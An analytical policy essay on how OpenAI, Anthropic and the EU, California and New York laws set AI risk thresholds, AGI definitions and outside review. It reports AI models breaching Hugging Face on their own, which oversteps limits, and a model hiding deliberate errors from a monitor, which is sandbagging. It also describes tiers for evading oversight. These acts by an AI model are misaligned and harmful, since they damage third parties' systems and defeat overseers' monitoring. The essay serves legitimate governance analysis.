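Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported that view. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried several ways into Hugging Face and combined previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, read the policy the same way and asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation.

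Johnson also explained how someone could reach the opposite conclusion. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have been severe enough. The threshold might require, for example, taking control of an operating system's core. That route also requires success against many hardened critical systems, and a break-in at one company is weak evidence of that.

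The critics have a stronger case under the other route, which covers a model that is given a general goal and then devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. The models had such a goal and pursued it without human guidance. It is unclear whether their strategy was new or their targets were hardened, because the policy defines neither term precisely enough.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. His request was fair under either reading. Thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was not involved in the breach. By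 the same cautious standard, the models that broke into Hugging Face were also candidates for the Critical rating.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when safety experts said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the protections against misalignment that its policy required. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also found the framework unclear on whether the protections depended on this second condition. After the July breach, in which the models had reportedly worked alone for days, Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

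In both disputes, the company that would have to pay for the safeguards also decided what the ambiguous wording meant. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion this creates by publishing worked examples of what would and would not cross each threshold, before it has a model close to one.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, also attached direct financial consequences to reaching AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) gives the history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

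The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague for a contract worth billions. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement instead used a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is a poor measure of generality, because a system that excelled at one very profitable job could pass, while a more general one that was expensive to run might fail.

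The companies changed the terms twice in six months.

| | Earlier agreement | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI declared AGI | OpenAI declared AGI and an independent expert panel verified it | No role for a declaration in the announced terms |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Ended at AGI | Lasted through 2032, even after AGI | Last through 2032, but are no longer exclusive |
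| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | A share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap |

Some of Microsoft's rights still depended on AGI after October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said that its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It also kept the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service until AGI. In return, OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier agreement had barred, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

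In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement doesn't mention the clause, but none of the terms it lists still depend on AGI.

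While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had a strong reason to resist. OpenAI did not declare it, probably in part because a doubtful claim could have started a legal fight with the partner that supplied much of its money and computing power. The expert panel made a weak claim even less attractive, because OpenAI would have gained nothing until the panel agreed.

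In September 2026, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI, five months after the clause appeared to end. His remark apparently didn't change any payments or need a panel's approval. OpenAI had less to gain from the claim than before, and much less to lose. The end of the clause also removed one of the few arrangements that would have required independent experts to judge an AGI claim.

Companies have other reasons to avoid the label. It might prompt calls for stricter regulation and lead customers to expect a model to do any job. A company raising money may also prefer to describe AGI as close but not yet achieved, because investors are paying for future growth. The simple prediction therefore fits vague remarks to journalists much better than formal declarations that have consequences.

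### Outside testers and the gap in self-improvement

Outside testers can make it harder for a company to understate risk, but OpenAI does not use them for every rating. In *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the author lists the testers named in GPT-5.5's system card:

| Subject | Outside testers |
|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
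| Cybersecurity | Irregular, the same US centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Sandbagging | Apollo Research |
| AI self-improvement | None |

The lack of outside testers matters most for self-improvement. An outside group can test a model's biology knowledge with its own questions, but the High threshold for self-improvement concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI has the best evidence of that, and it also has the most to gain from faster research.

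METR has partly filled the gap. In 2025 it assessed GPT-5 for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. These assessments cover related dangers, but they don't determine OpenAI's self-improvement rating.

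OpenAI can also decide whether outsiders check its evaluations. In its first Preparedness Framework, it promised checks by independent auditors, but the 2025 version provides for outside review only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

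Anthropic has let METR examine its reasoning as well as its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

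Much of Anthropic's case rested on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR reached its own view from other evidence, including its tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

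METR's best guess in its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July. But METR attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the rating could stop being accurate as soon as the models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

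Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it. The threshold needed outside review because Anthropic had revised it shortly before judging its own models against it, though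 the revision may have been sensible.

METR had much better access for this work, including extensive private data. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other companies speed up their own AI development. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it described the missing evidence where it could.

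The redactions expose a tension between transparency and commercial secrecy that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had discussed in September. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators too. The most useful evidence about self-improvement is often what a company most wants to keep from competitors.

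On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement would not be a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

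The last objection is the most serious. METR's ties to Anthropic have not stopped it from criticising the company's evidence in all three reviews and questioning a threshold decision in one. But METR can't change a rating, delay a release or insist on remaining a reviewer. In the earlier formula, METR makes exposure more likely, but Anthropic largely controls how much is exposed.

### Lowering safeguards when a rival does less

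Competition can weaken safeguards even when a company rates its model honestly. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protections. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this clause an escape hatch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* mostly welcomes it but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than the rival. The post values OpenAI's promise to share information that supports the comparison, and suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

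If a high rating always required the same expensive safeguards, a company under pressure from a careless rival might be tempted to lower a model's rating. OpenAI's clause lets it keep the rating and openly reduce the safeguards instead, so the public still learns how dangerous the model is. Anthropic ended its unilateral commitments partly for the same reason.

The condition that a company remain more protective than its rival also limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But a careless developer that didn't follow it could still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. If that developer had almost no safeguards, the condition would require very little of OpenAI.

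OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the rival's system was comparable and whether the overall risk had risen. An outside evaluator with access to both companies would be better placed to make these judgements, but the clause does not require one.

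## How laws use general capability and risk tiers

Until recently, AI developers could choose whether to have a safety policy. The EU and California now require the leading developers to have one, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws first use a rough proxy for general capability, usually the amount of computation used in training, to determine which developers they cover. They then base those developers' obligations on specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

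None of the three laws defines AGI or attaches a duty to it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main dangers | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyber attacks and serious crimes, escape from control | Same as California |
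| Harm that counts | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The EU's test for systemic risk

The AI Act regulates most AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently, according to the definition reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. This definition comes closer to the idea of AGI than anything else in the three laws, but it requires much less than Competent AGI, since ordinary large language models meet it.

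Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add a model that it decides has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computation its training used. Developers can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

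According to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality" and also of systemic risk. Lawmakers therefore hoped that one number could indicate a model's position on both a capability scale and a risk scale.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers.

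### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice offers developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who sign to set risk tiers, as the companies were already doing. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Developers must also outline the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Anthropic has dropped a similar promise from its policy.

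Developers must set risk tiers for CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. For any other danger it identifies, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Tiers may also take account of a model's tendencies, so a developer could place a deceptive model in a higher tier than an honest one with the same skills. The capability thresholds in company policies don't allow this.

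Developers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must set this level in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a release. They can revise the framework, but they must explain the change and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

### California and New York

California's law requires developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The company decides how many tiers to have and where to set them.

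The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company can't claim this exemption on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information, so the baseline resembles the one Anthropic chose in 2023.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the computing threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*. The final law states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

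The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's figures for computation, revenue and harm. The first version also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final text omits this clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

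New York is stricter in other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both laws may face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

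### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code. The framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a far higher threshold, so an attack that killed 60 people would be severe only under the Frontier Governance Framework.

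The tiers have barely changed to match. In cybersecurity and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 still follow High and Critical, which OpenAI designed for much larger disasters. A model might help a criminal group shut down a poorly protected hospital, killing dozens of people, and still be in Tier 1 because the group used known methods. OpenAI could catch such a case when it estimates the remaining risk, but the tier wouldn't draw attention to it.

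The tiers for loss of control are new, and they combine a capability ladder with a test of stealth.

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
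| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Evades control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out |

OpenAI doesn't explain how to rate a model that is further along in one column than the other. GPT-6 Astra may be such a model. It succeeded in hiding deliberate errors from a monitor, which points toward Tier 2, but its substandard work for Epoch is closer to Tier 1. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

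OpenAI sets no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code requires tiers for manipulation, so the published framework appears to fall short. The published version is only a summary, though, and the one OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

Astra's Critical rating also puts it in Tier 3 of the cybersecurity scale, the highest tier in the May framework. The Code asks for at least one tier that the model has not reached. Unless OpenAI has since added a Tier 4, its cybersecurity scale no longer meets that requirement.

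OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its Frontier Governance Framework because the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, use different definitions of harm and apply regardless of how much computation a model took. California and New York require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document for California. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework would therefore not automatically break California's rule, though a materially false statement about managing catastrophic risk still could. The difference matters most at the Critical level, where only the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high.

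### Computing power as a gate

A developer can calculate a model's training computation before anyone has tested the model, and can estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is:

> Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, favoring those that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Developers can easily estimate training computation in advance, and outsiders can verify it reasonably well. A Levels of AGI score would be hard to determine before training and hard for outsiders to verify.

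The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that the level of ability it represents changes as training methods improve. Epoch AI's estimated doubling times for algorithmic efficiency imply a 6-fold to 256-fold improvement over three years. A model as capable as one that needed 10^25 operations to train in 2023 might therefore need less than a fifth of that in 2026, and the presumption would not apply to it.

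Distillation creates a similar gap, because the small model gains abilities that took the larger one far more computation to learn. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by counting the original model's training in the test for whether a smaller variant is general-purpose. California and New York have no explicit rule for distilled models.

Laws that apply only to general-purpose models can also miss dangerous specialized ones. California's law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so it would not cover a system built solely to design proteins, however much computation that system used.

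The EU's threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep training larger ones. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The legal category is meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so an ageing model should eventually drop out of it, but the model's training computation never falls.

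France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The official text from late July kept the threshold at 10^25.

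Regulators could instead measure general ability directly. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the frontier, does this with a "General Capability Threshold". A company whose models score below the threshold can rely on cheap tests, while one whose models score above it must test more thoroughly for specific dangers. These scores track ability more closely than computation does, but nobody knows them until the model exists. A company that wants to avoid the expensive testing also has a reason not to draw out its model's best performance.

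The EU has the best basic design of the three. It uses computation for a quick first classification, but developers can argue that a model above the threshold is not at the frontier, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. California's lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers, so correcting a mistake in its coverage takes new legislation.

### Should a law name AGI?

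The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (October 2023) proposes the strictest duties in the top tier shown for any system that takes 10^27 operations to train or has "AGI potential". An international agency would have to approve the developer's safety plan in advance. The institute defined AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable cognitive task at the level of a human expert. It borrowed the label ASL-4 for the top tier and defined the tier below by specific dangers.

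A trigger of this kind could cover unlisted harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes three routes to harm, but a very capable general system might cause harm by another. The trigger would also give governments a say in whether anyone should build such a system. Laws that require companies to publish and follow their own frameworks mostly leave that decision to the companies. Because the trigger concerns potential, it could apply before AGI exists, when a refusal could still make a difference.

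However, the definition would be hard to enforce. If AGI must do every valuable cognitive task at expert level, a developer could avoid the definition by leaving its model bad at one of them. "Potential to enable AGI" is too broad, since almost any leading model might contribute to a future AGI when combined with other techniques. A court would have to choose a standard between the two, with expert witnesses who disagree about what AGI is. Microsoft and OpenAI were much freer to write a workable test into their contract, but its terms no longer depend on one.

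A legal trigger would also change what companies say. If Greg Brockman's claim about AGI had required OpenAI to ask an international agency for permission, the company's lawyers would probably have argued that Astra fell well short of AGI.

The proposal partly avoided these problems by adding a threshold of 10^27 operations. In practice, this threshold would determine coverage in most cases, and AGI potential would be a backup criterion for efficient systems that fall below it. That is a reasonable arrangement, but AGI potential would be hardest to assess in those efficient systems.

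A law could instead be based on the automation of AI research. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory federal rules based on capabilities. The rules would include shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successive generations of better AI by themselves. Lehane also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI would benefit from shaping such rules, and it hasn't proposed a numerical threshold that would bind it. But regulators could at least compare the pace of research from year to year, without having to decide how broad a model's abilities must be to count as general.
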